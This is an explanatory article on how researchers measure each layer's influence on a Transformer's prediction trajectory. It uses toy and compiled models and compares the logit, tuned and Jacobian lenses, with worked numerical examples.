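# Using a Toy Transformer to Measure How Each Layer Influences a Model's Prediction Trajectory

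## What is a prediction trajectory, and how can a layer influence it?

A Transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of items, called tokens, through a stack of layers. Most current language models are Transformers, and their basic task is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The model's actual output comes only from the top of the stack. But the vectors passed between layers all have the same size, so the step that turns the final vector into probabilities can also be applied to earlier ones. Applying it after every layer gives a sequence of predictions called the prediction trajectory, which researchers use to study how an answer develops and how each layer affects it. Some of this work uses toy Transformers, which are small models trained on tasks simple enough that researchers can compare the models' computation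 with a known answer.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector, $h_0$. At each token position, $h_0$ is the starting value of a vector to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It describes a layer as "reading" from the stream through a linear projection and "writing" to it by adding a vector.

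A layer has two parts. Its attention sublayer moves information between positions. It computes a query vector for each position, compares it with the key vectors from that position and all earlier ones, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to sum a third set of vectors, called values. Several units called heads each do this in parallel, and the sublayer adds their outputs. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Some toy models omit the MLP.

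Before a sublayer reads the stream, layer normalisation (LN) rescales the vector to a standard size. In the usual modern design, called pre-norm, this affects only the copy that the sublayer reads, and the stream itself stays as it was. With layers numbered from 1 to $L$, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also number them, layer $l$ does this:

$$h'_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{LN}(h_{l-1})), \qquad h_l = h'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{LN}(h'_l))$$

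Call the sum of the two additions $g_l$, the write of layer $l$. Then $h_l = h_{l-1} + g_l$, and the final state is

$$h_L = h_0 + g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_L$$

This sum is exact. It is also slightly misleading, because its terms are not independent: layer $l$ computes $g_l$ from $h_{l-1}$, which already contains every earlier write. Most of the difficulty in measuring a layer's influence comes from that. (The original Transformer normalised the stream itself after each addition. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, consider it unclear whether a layer-by-layer reading suits that older design.)

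After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the normalised final state into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, $z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, $p(v) = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$.

A Transformer with no layers predicts the next token by multiplying the current token's embedding by the unembedding. Because no information moves between positions, it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack" (Elhage et al.). Deeper models keep this direct path from embedding to unembedding as the $h_0$ term of the sum, so a trajectory can start with an informative prediction.

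### Following the trajectory

The prediction after layer $l$ is

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_l)), \qquad l = 0, 1, \dots, L$$

A model with $L$ layers therefore gives $L+1$ distributions at each position, and $p_L$ is the model's actual output. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) coined the name "prediction trajectory" for such a sequence in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. *Belief-Trajectory Energy* (2026) uses the definition above and measures how much the prediction changes from each layer to the next. The simplest readout, known as the logit lens, applies the model's own unembedding to every state.

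Language-model vocabularies range from about 50,000 to more than 250,000 tokens, so researchers usually summarize the distribution instead of inspecting all of it. The simplest summaries are the probability of the correct token and its rank among all tokens. Another summary, the logit margin, is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities because the softmax denominator cancels, which makes the margin much easier to divide among layers than a probability.

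Three more quantities come from information theory. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, measures how spread out a distribution is. Cross-entropy, when one token is correct, is minus the logarithm of the probability on that token; training minimises its average. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

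In an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, where A is correct, the readout after layer 1 gives each token a probability of 0.25. After layer 2, it gives A 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. With logarithms to base 2, entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.36 and cross-entropy from 2 bits to 0.51. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.64 bits. In the opposite direction it is 0.62, so the order of the arguments matters. If layer 2 had given the 0.7 to B instead, entropy and KL divergence would be the same, but cross-entropy would rise to 3.32 bits, because the prediction would have moved just as far and become just as confident, but in favor of a wrong token.

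The meaning of a divergence also depends on the reference distribution. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) tracks the target token's log probability and the entropy. It also compares adjacent layers' readouts by averaging the KL divergence in both directions, so a small value means that one layer changed the readout little. Belrose and colleagues compare each readout with the final output, so a small value means that the remaining layers make little net change. In a toy task, the correct distribution can serve as a third reference.

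### Three meanings of influence

"Layer 3 matters for this prediction" can refer to what a reader can extract from the state after layer 3, what layer 3 contributes directly to the output, or what would happen without layer 3. People treat these as the same question, but the answers often differ.

How well a prediction can be read from $h_l$ depends on everything up to layer $l$. The size of the change from $p_{l-1}$ to $p_l$ also depends on the readout, so it cannot be credited to layer $l$ alone. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied Transformers that classify rows of data tables. When they trained a separate decoder for each layer, the early layers already gave good predictions that the model's original decoder could not extract. A flat stretch in a trajectory may therefore mean that the information is missing or that the readout cannot extract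 it. Conversely, a linear probe, which is a linear map from a layer's activations to some quantity of interest, can recover a quantity that the model does not use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probes as evidence of where information resides and ask for interventions before drawing causal conclusions.

The direct contribution of layer $l$ is the part of the final logits that comes from $g_l$ passing straight to the unembedding. Write $w_a$ and $w_b$ for the rows of $W_U$ that belong to the correct token $a$ and a wrong token $b$, and $s$ for the factor by which the final normalisation divides on this input. Leaving aside the other constants of the normalisation, which fold into the weights, the margin splits up as

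$$z_a - z_b = \frac{(w_a - w_b)\cdot h_0}{s} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{(w_a - w_b)\cdot g_l}{s}$$

The terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) computed them for single MLP units and attention channels in eighteen models. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Another component may therefore cancel most of a large direct contribution.

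The total effect is the change in the final output when a researcher removes or replaces $g_l$ and recomputes all later layers. This kind of intervention is an ablation. If $\tilde g_k$ is what layer $k$ writes after the removal of $g_l$, the final state changes by

$$\Delta h_L = -g_l + \sum_{k>l} (\tilde g_k - g_k)$$

The direct contribution covers only the $-g_l$. The remaining sum is the response of the later layers, and it can go either way.

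Removing a layer does more damage when later layers depend on what it writes. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes an example in a two-layer toy model that predicts the next state of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. In one of the solutions the model learns, attention in layer 1 looks at the previous state, so the stream at each position carries a pair of neighbouring states. Attention in layer 2 then finds earlier pairs that match the current state and pools what came next to estimate the transition probabilities. In an idealised version where the unembedding picks up nothing from the stored pairs, layer 1 would not change the readout, so its direct contribution would be zero, but removing it would leave layer 2 with nothing to match.

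Later layers can also reduce the effect of an ablation, which is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one attention layer in a language model was ablated, a later attention layer partly compensated by substantially increasing its own direct effect on the logits. A layer with a large direct contribution may therefore have a small total effect.

Even the question "what would change without it?" has more than one answer. In a twelve-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture, Oskin counted 53 units and channels that carry 90% of a prediction and 13 whose removal changes the answer. Only 8 are enough to produce the same token with all the others at that position set to zero. Being necessary is different from being sufficient, and a large direct contribution doesn't imply either.

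The length of $g_l$ is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) shifted intermediate states by equal amounts in different directions. At almost every layer, shifts along the directions that the output is sensitive to changed the prediction orders of magnitude more than shifts along the other directions.

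### Refinement or intermediate results?

How far the three measures should agree depends on what layers do. According to the iterative-inference hypothesis, each layer refines a running guess. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes this as every layer's update moving the hidden state towards lower loss. If the hypothesis is right, a trajectory shows the model's computation more or less directly, and the step from $p_{l-1}$ to $p_l$ represents what layer $l$ does fairly well.

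The idea comes from residual networks for images, which also add each block's output to a running state. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argued that successive blocks improve an estimate of the same features instead of each building a new level of abstraction. They pointed out that deleting almost any one block barely hurt such networks, whereas deleting any layer of a conventional network left it near chance. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, added a derivation. Expanding the loss around each intermediate state gives, to first order,

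$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_0) + \sum_{l=1}^{L} g_l \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{l-1}}$$

so training, which lowers the left side, pushes each write to point against the gradient. The approximation holds when writes are small. In their image networks this fitted the higher blocks best; in some of the networks the lowest blocks changed the state drastically and looked more like builders of new representations.

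Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient measurement on a Transformer, Pythia 6.9B. In every layer, the cosine between the layer's write and the gradient was negative at least 95 per cent of the time. That is far from chance in a space of about eight million dimensions, but the cosines never exceeded 0.05 in size, so most of each write pointed away from the direction of steepest descent. Also, if the gradient is computed through the later layers, a write that only stores something useful for them will have a negative cosine too. The result is therefore evidence that layers tend to reduce the loss, but only weak evidence that they do so by improving a guess.

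The rival view is that layers build intermediate results that do not appear as guesses in any readout. Elhage and colleagues supply the mechanism by treating the residual stream as a communication channel, in which a layer can leave information in one subspace for a particular later layer to use. Embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for passing information between layers. Training allows this because, as Mudarisov and colleagues stress, the loss applies only at the output and constrains an intermediate state only through how later layers use it. The pair-storing layer of the Markov-chain model works this way.

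Rezaei Balef and colleagues call iterative inference and the view of networks as specialised circuits "non-competing", which seems right, since one network can store results in some layers and refine a guess in others. How much networks do of each is still an open question, and recent evidence points both ways. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reasoned that if layers refine a guess, running some of them again should help, and found modest but consistent gains in accuracy from repeating a block of layers in models with frozen weights. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) followed the ranking of the answer options through four language models on multiple-choice questions. Readout accuracy stayed near the 25 per cent expected from chance until one particular layer, then jumped rather than rising gradually. For a Qwen model on commonsense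 questions, accuracy went from 26 per cent before that layer to 87 per cent after it, and finished at 86 per cent.

The rival view predicts a jump like that. But every layer was read through the final unembedding, so the jump may mark either the layer where the answer forms or the layer where an existing answer first takes a form that the unembedding picks up. Distinguishing the two requires knowing which intermediate results should be present and looking for them directly, and nobody has a list of those results for commonsense questions.

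## Why use a toy Transformer, and how is one chosen?

A task that researchers design themselves does come with such a list. They write the rule that generates the data, so they can calculate the right prediction and work out which intermediate results would lead to it. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained small Transformers on a Markov chain with two symbols. In one of their examples, a 0 changes to a 1 with probability 0.2 and a 1 changes to a 0 with probability 0.3, so the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.2 after a 0 and 0.7 after a 1. The lowest average cross-entropy any model can reach on this source is 0.79 bits per symbol. A model that ignores the sequence and always gives 1 a probability of 0.4, its long-run frequency, gets 0.97.

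With natural text, researchers know which token came next but not how probable it was. If a readout gives that token a low probability, the prediction may be bad, or it may be good and the token unlikely. With the Markov chain, researchers can calculate $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p_l)$ at every position, where $p^*$ is the correct distribution and $p_l$ is the readout after layer $l$. They can then measure how much the error changes from one layer to the next, which they can't do by comparing readouts with the model's own final output.

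The designer also chooses how many sequential steps the task requires. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it, form only in models with at least two attention layers. A designer can therefore directly test what a second layer makes possible by training a one-layer and a two-layer model on the same repeated sequences.

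Small models also make exhaustive experiments practical. A six-layer model has 64 subsets of layers, so a researcher can try removing each one. GPT-3 has 96 layers and about $8 \times 10^{28}$ subsets. Small models are also easier to retrain, which matters just as much because one training run may not be typical. The loss of a one-layer model on Markov data can have both a correct minimum and a bad one, and *Local to Global* (2024), a follow-up paper, examines how the starting weights affect which one training reaches. Makkuva and colleagues averaged their measurements over five runs for this kind of model.

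A large model may not work the same way as a toy model. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write in *Unboxing the Black Box* that knowledge may transfer from toy models to large ones if the universality hypothesis is true, that is, if similar features and circuits recur across models and tasks.

### Models that learn their own solution

The attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues have one or two layers and no MLPs. With the attention weights held fixed, their logits are a linear function of the input tokens, so they split exactly into a sum over paths from input to output. The team also left out MLPs because it had had much less success in understanding them. The architecture is simplified, but the models learned from ordinary text with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the correct distribution is unknown, and the table of one head's effects on the logits has about 2.5 billion entries.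 A software bug also distorted the published diagram of how heads in the two layers connect, and the corrected version showed that two induction heads drew on an additional first-layer head. Such mistakes are easier to catch when the correct answer is known.

Models trained on a known random process have a correct answer to check measurements against. For the chain above, Makkuva and colleagues used a one-layer Transformer with a single attention head, a residual stream of width 4 and sequences of 1,024 symbols. The vector that attention added to the residual stream was about 1 per cent as long as the resulting state. This is the right result because the next symbol depends only on the current one, so information from earlier symbols doesn't improve the prediction. Other processes, such as Mess3, which has three hidden states, require the model to combine evidence from many positions.

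In-context tasks hide a new problem in each sequence. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained a model with 6 layers, 6 heads per layer, width 192 and 2.8 million parameters. Each sequence lists inputs and outputs of a secret function on the numbers 0 to 15. Half the time the function is a rotation, which adds a constant and wraps around at 16, and otherwise it is any one-to-one mapping. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of a rotation as the evidence comes in. If every pair fits, it is 0.5 after one pair, 0.938 after two and 0.995 after three. ("Bayesian wind tunnel" is the name for tasks of this type, where the exact Bayesian answer is available for comparison.)

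Small language models trained on simple text are the toy models closest to real ones. The best-known collection of such text is TinyStories, a set of synthetic stories in a young child's vocabulary that Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li published in 2023. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write fluent stories from it. But no formula gives the correct next-word distribution for a story, so these models are better for checking whether a finding holds for language than for establishing the finding in the first place.

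### Compiled models

In all of these models, researchers know the right output but still have to discover how the layers produce it. With a compiled model, they know that as well. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a Transformer, with no training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a Transformer. An operation that acts on each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head. The compiler works out which operations depend on which and what values each variable can take. It then translates the operations and places them in layers so that each comes after those it depends on. Each variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream.

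Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It has two steps, which are to mark each "x" with a 1 and then to average the marks. The compiled model has two layers and a 14-dimensional residual stream, of which 12 dimensions hold the input. For the input x, a, c, x, the other two dimensions hold these values:

| State | Mark for "x" | Fraction so far |
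|---|---|---|
| $h_0$ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| $h_1$ | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| $h_2$ | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

The output step reads only the last column, so layer 1 has a direct contribution of exactly zero, like the idealised pair-storing layer in the Markov-chain model. Yet removing layer 1's write turns every output into 0. Layer 2 supplies the whole answer directly. The attention sublayer of layer 1 and the MLP of layer 2 do nothing, and exist only because every layer must have both parts. Any method that assigns influence to either is therefore wrong, and few other settings allow us to say this with certainty.

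The main drawback of RASP programs for studying prediction trajectories is that they return a definite answer. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the language cannot express computation in which components raise or lower the probability of a token. Compiled models are therefore useful for testing interventions but poorly suited to testing whether a lens follows a gradually changing distribution.

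Writing RASP is slow, which limited the number of test models. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, collected 121 programs with their compiled models, the largest with 2.7 million parameters. They tried to automate the writing with GPT-4 Turbo, but it got only 57 of 101 test programs right. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had AI agents write weights directly, without RASP or training. On 13 algorithmic tasks, every run with Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100 per cent accuracy on 2,000 new examples, and the smallest models with perfect scores on the development examples had a median of 166 parameters. One of these models finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeating a single block 1,000 times, each time replacing the pair $(A, B)$ with $(|A-B|, \min(A,B))$, so the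 correct intermediate result is available after every repetition. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) adds compiled layers to an already trained language model.

### Is a compiled model too unlike a trained one?

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero. Its features also aren't in superposition, meaning they don't share dimensions by using overlapping directions. A method could succeed on such a model simply because everything is neatly separated.

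Thurnherr and Scheurer reply that a method that can interpret trained models should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so compiled models are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious. They call such tests a "minimum bar" and point out that some methods may rely on properties that only trained models have, so researchers should examine a failure on a compiled model before discarding the method.

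Compiled models can be made messier by compressing them, but the program can then stop being an exact description of the model, which is the reason for using a compiled model. Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and the "x"-counting model worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8. It had switched to a different encoding of the target positions, so the program no longer described it exactly.

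Gupta and colleagues instead train a new network to match the compiled one. They run the compiled model on one input, replace the output of one component with its value on another input, and record the result. Then they make the same replacement in the corresponding component of the new network and train it to give the same result. Components with no counterpart in the program can still do part of the computation, so they also replace the outputs of those components and penalise any change in the network's output. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of replacement gave the right output every time on validation data, which usually took 1 to 8 hours on one GPU.

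The resulting models' weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained models. Gupta and colleagues also ran an automatic circuit-finding method on 11 tasks and removed everything the method rejected. After the removal, the models' accuracy was closer to that of ordinary models than Tracr models' accuracy was. The collection has 86 models, and others have extended it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labels the roles of 163 components in 84 circuits. Training such models can take a lot of compute, though. One in *MIB* (2025), with 6 layers and width 64, took 70 hours to train on an H100 GPU.

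This answers the complaint about unrealistic weights fairly well, but the training has side effects. Gradients in these models are very small, which may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly on them. Lindner and colleagues warned about this kind of misleading failure. Replacing components outside the circuit with zeros also changed the output, although replacing them with their averages did not. The more fundamental limitation is that the researchers decided in advance which layer does what, so such a model can show whether a measurement finds each layer's assigned role, but not how an ordinary model would divide the same work among its layers.

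That requires models that learn freely, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world Transformers. A compromise is to train a model normally while forcing most of its weights to zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes how the remaining weights form compact, readable circuits, which come from training rather than a compiler.

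### Design choices that change the measurements

The number of layers a toy Transformer needs depends on the steps of its task. *Weights to Code* (2026) trained small Transformers from which one can extract a program, with three runs for each design. A one-layer model learned to add the last two inputs in every run with a single attention head, but in none without attention. Finding the parity of the last two inputs took both a head and an MLP. With only the head, the error was barely smaller than that of always answering one half. The order of the steps also matters. The "x"-counting program has only two steps, but it needs two layers because its MLP step comes first and each layer runs attention before its MLP. Extra layers are useful for checking that a measure gives idle layers a score of zero, but in a trained model they may not stay idle, because training can spread one step over several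 layers.

A wider residual stream has more room for intermediate results in dimensions that the unembedding ignores. In a narrow stream, these results may have to overlap with the directions that carry the prediction. A result that only a later layer uses then shifts the readout and registers as a direct contribution. In a very narrow toy model, a layer that stores information can therefore look like one that refines the prediction.

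Leaving out MLPs makes attribution simpler, but it excludes tasks like parity and about two thirds of a standard Transformer's parameters. Leaving out layer normalisation, as Tracr and the Markov-chain model do, prevents the removal of one write from rescaling the contributions of the others. With normalisation, if removing one write halves the length of the final state, the final normalisation divides by half as much, so every remaining contribution to the logit margin doubles even though no later layer has responded. This effect is present in most language models, and a toy model without normalisation can't be used to study it.

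Many models use tied embeddings, where the same matrix serves as embedding and unembedding. Leaving position and normalisation aside, the score of token $v$ in the first readout is then the dot product of its embedding with that of the current token. If all embeddings have the same length, the current token scores highest. The trajectory therefore starts with a prediction that the current token will repeat, which the layers have to correct wherever it is wrong.

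In the two-symbol chain, this can stop training from finding the answer. Let $p$ be the probability that a 0 changes to a 1, and $q$ the probability that a 1 changes to a 0. When $p + q > 1$, a 1 is less likely after a 1 than after a 0, so the direct path pushes the prediction in the wrong direction. Makkuva and colleagues proved that in this case a one-layer model with tied embeddings has bad local minima, where it ignores the sequence and predicts the long-run frequency. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, their tied model gave a probability of about 0.38 for a 1 after a 0, instead of 0.5. Either untying the embeddings or adding layers fixed this. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reported a related effect in a larger language model, OLMo-1B. It compared tied and untied versions using a lens fitted to each layer, and found that the tied version's early-layer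 readouts were further from the final output.

Positional encoding affects which solutions are possible. Learned position embeddings add a vector for each position to $h_0$, where every layer and probe can read it. Rotary encoding acts on queries and keys inside attention and adds no position vector to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that position embeddings in the stream make a second algorithm for induction available. Two models with the same depth and task may therefore use their layers differently.

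Finally, the task should not let the model store the answers unless the researcher wants to study storage. If a chain has fixed probabilities, the model can store them in its weights. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prevented this by drawing a new one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols for every sequence. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such mappings and the model trained on 100,000, so it has to work out the possible answers from each sequence.

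This can go too far. Dalal and colleagues also tried giving the symbols new meanings in every sequence, with a header that listed their order. On the rotation task, the average error in the entropy of the predictions rose from 0.12 to 1.28 bits, and the model failed to tell rotations from other mappings. Arbitrary symbols with fixed meanings did not cause this problem. Layer measurements on the failed model would describe a different computation from the one the task was meant to require, so it is worth comparing the final output with the correct distribution before measuring any layer.

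## How can a prediction be read out after every layer?

Once a toy model's final output matches the correct distribution, researchers can study how the prediction developed across layers. One method is to decode every intermediate state with the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as the model does with its last state. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains why this may not work well for earlier states. The residual stream has no built-in axes, so each layer can store a concept along whichever direction works for the layers after it, and only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$.

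The final state is $h_l$ plus everything the later layers write:

$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k>l} g_k$$

A lens turns $h_l$ into a distribution without running those layers, so it needs a substitute for the sum. The three main lenses use different substitutes, and their readouts therefore answer different questions:

| Lens | Substitute for the remaining writes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | What would the model predict if computation stopped now? |
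| Tuned lens | A linear function of $h_l$ plus a constant, fitted to the final output | What is the best linear forecast of the final output? |
| Jacobian lens | The later layers' average response to small changes in $h_l$ | What does this state dispose the model to say, now or later? |

### The logit lens

The logit lens leaves out the sum, so its readout is the $p_l$ from the first section, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_l))$. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the method.

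In the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the readouts gradually converged on the final prediction. The early guesses were often wrong but sensible. For example, after "GPT-3, an aut", the lens at first gave "oreceptor" instead of the correct "oregressive". For most tokens, the eventual top guess already ranked high by the middle layers. An exception occurred in a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". The second "plasma" became the top guess only in the last few layers, although the model could have copied it from the first.

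The post also shows that a trajectory can look different depending on what each readout is compared with. The KL divergence between the readout and the final output fell sharply after the first layer, and nostalgebraist took this to mean that the model discards its input almost at once. Two commenters suggested also measuring the divergence from the input. By that measure, the change after the first layer was far smaller, and some rare tokens stayed visible for many layers.

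nostalgebraist gave two reasons why the lens works. First, each layer adds to the stream, so information stays where it is by default, and the axes tend to stay the same unless there is a reason to change them. Second, training usually penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work, because a model could rotate its state at every layer and still perform the same computation, in which case the lens's output would be meaningless.

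A two-dimensional example shows how this affects the measurement of layers. Suppose there are two possible tokens, no normalisation, and a logit margin $m$ equal to the first coordinate of the state. The probability of the correct token is then $1/(1+e^{-m})$. On some input, the state after layer 1 is $h_1 = (0, 3)$. Layer 2 writes $(y, -y)$, where $y$ is the second coordinate, so it adds $(3, -3)$ and the final state is $h_2 = (3, 0)$. The model gives the correct token a probability of 0.95, but the logit lens gives 0.50 after layer 1, because the 3 that decides the answer is still on an axis the unembedding does not use. Layer 2 only moves the 3 from one axis to the other, yet it appears to produce the whole prediction, and it would also get all the credit in a count of direct contributions.

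Something similar seems to happen in real models. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for about the first two thirds of GPT-Neo-2.7B. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. An extended version that also runs the model's last layer before decoding only partly solved the problem.

They also measured the bias of the lens by averaging its distributions over a large sample of text and comparing the result with the average of the model's final distributions. With an unbiased lens, the two averages agree, even if the individual readouts are poor. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they diverged by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes from the same family, differ by 0.0068 bits. With a bias this large, one can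 predict which tokens will gain probability in later layers without looking at the input. A big step in the trajectory may therefore reflect a correction that the layer makes on every input rather than processing specific to this one.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues repaired the lens in two steps. First, they noted that the remaining writes may be far from zero on average, so a fitted constant $b_l$ is a better substitute than nothing. The second problem was that the axes change with depth. In Pythia 12B, the way the coordinates vary together differs more and more between layers the further apart they are, even after the removal of two coordinates with extreme values. They therefore added a matrix $A_l$ for each layer:

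$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_l h_l + b_l))$$

The model's own weights stay frozen. Fitting starts with $A_l$ as the identity matrix and $b_l$ at zero, which is the logit lens, and then changes both to minimise the average divergence from the final output:

$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_L \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l)\big)\right]$$

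Keeping the model's own $W_U$ reduces the number of values to fit, since $A_l$ has only as many rows as the stream has dimensions. Training a new unembedding for each layer instead took many more steps and often produced worse predictions. A full set of tuned lenses trained in less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

In the two-dimensional example, fitting the lens would give the map from $(x, y)$ to $(x+y, 0)$, provided that both coordinates vary across the data. This map turns $h_1 = (0, 3)$ into $(3, 0)$, so the readout after layer 1 becomes 0.95 and layer 2 now appears to contribute nothing. The model and input are unchanged, so the apparent contribution shifts from layer 2 to layer 1 only because of the choice of lens.

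The tuned lens had consistently lower perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) than the logit lens across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between independently trained models. A lens fitted to one layer usually performed only slightly worse on neighbouring layers. The drop in performance was larger when the two layers differed more in how their coordinates varied together, which supports the idea that the axes drift gradually with depth.

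The tuned lens also had much less bias, partly because of how it is fitted. Without normalisation, the best $b_l$ satisfies $W_U^\top\,\mathbb{E}[q - p] = 0$, where $q$ is the lens's distribution and $p$ is the model's. If the vocabulary is small enough for the rows of $W_U$ to be linearly independent, as it often is in a toy model, the averages of $q$ and $p$ must be equal on the fitting data. Low bias in a toy model is therefore no evidence that the lens extracts useful information from the layer.

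### The Jacobian lens

A fitted map uses whatever in $h_l$ correlates with the final output, whether or not the later layers use it. Suppose the state in the example has a third coordinate that always equals the second, so that $h_1 = (0, 3, 3)$, but neither layer 2 nor the unembedding uses the third. The data don't determine how to divide the weight between the two equal coordinates, and gradient descent from the identity matrix would give each a weight of one half. If a researcher set the third coordinate to zero, the tuned lens's readout would fall from 0.95 to 0.82, while the model's output would stay the same.

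The Jacobian lens avoids this by using derivatives. A Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of one vector with respect to another, so each entry gives the change in one output coordinate per unit of a small change in one input coordinate. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, working at the AI company Anthropic, averaged the Jacobian of the final state over prompts, over positions $t$, and over each position $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

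$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,\text{prompt},\, t,\, t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_l h_l))$$

Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In the two-dimensional example, $h_2 = (x+y, 0)$, so with only the current position counted,

$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_1 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

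and the readout is again 0.95. With the unused copy added, its derivative is zero in the row that determines the margin, so the lens ignores it.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, uses basketball as an example to explain the difference between a regression and a derivative. The regression takes contexts in which the model represents basketball and predicts what it will represent by the end, including everything the later layers usually derive from basketball. The derivative measures what the model would become more likely to output if the basketball signal were slightly stronger.

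Later positions matter because a model often stores information before it needs it. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange" over a range of layers. It switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write, only in the final layers. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how models recognise danger, therefore treats the lens's output as what a model could say later, not as a next-token prediction. So this lens's sequence of readouts isn't a prediction trajectory in the usual sense. A version that counts only the current position, $t' = t$, comes closer to one.

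To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues used six kinds of prompt that require the model to work out an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. They chose the concepts in advance and recorded the highest rank each lens gave them at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six kinds. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step factual questions and word associations, but substantial for the other four, which included arithmetic and poetry. The tuned lens did worse than both.

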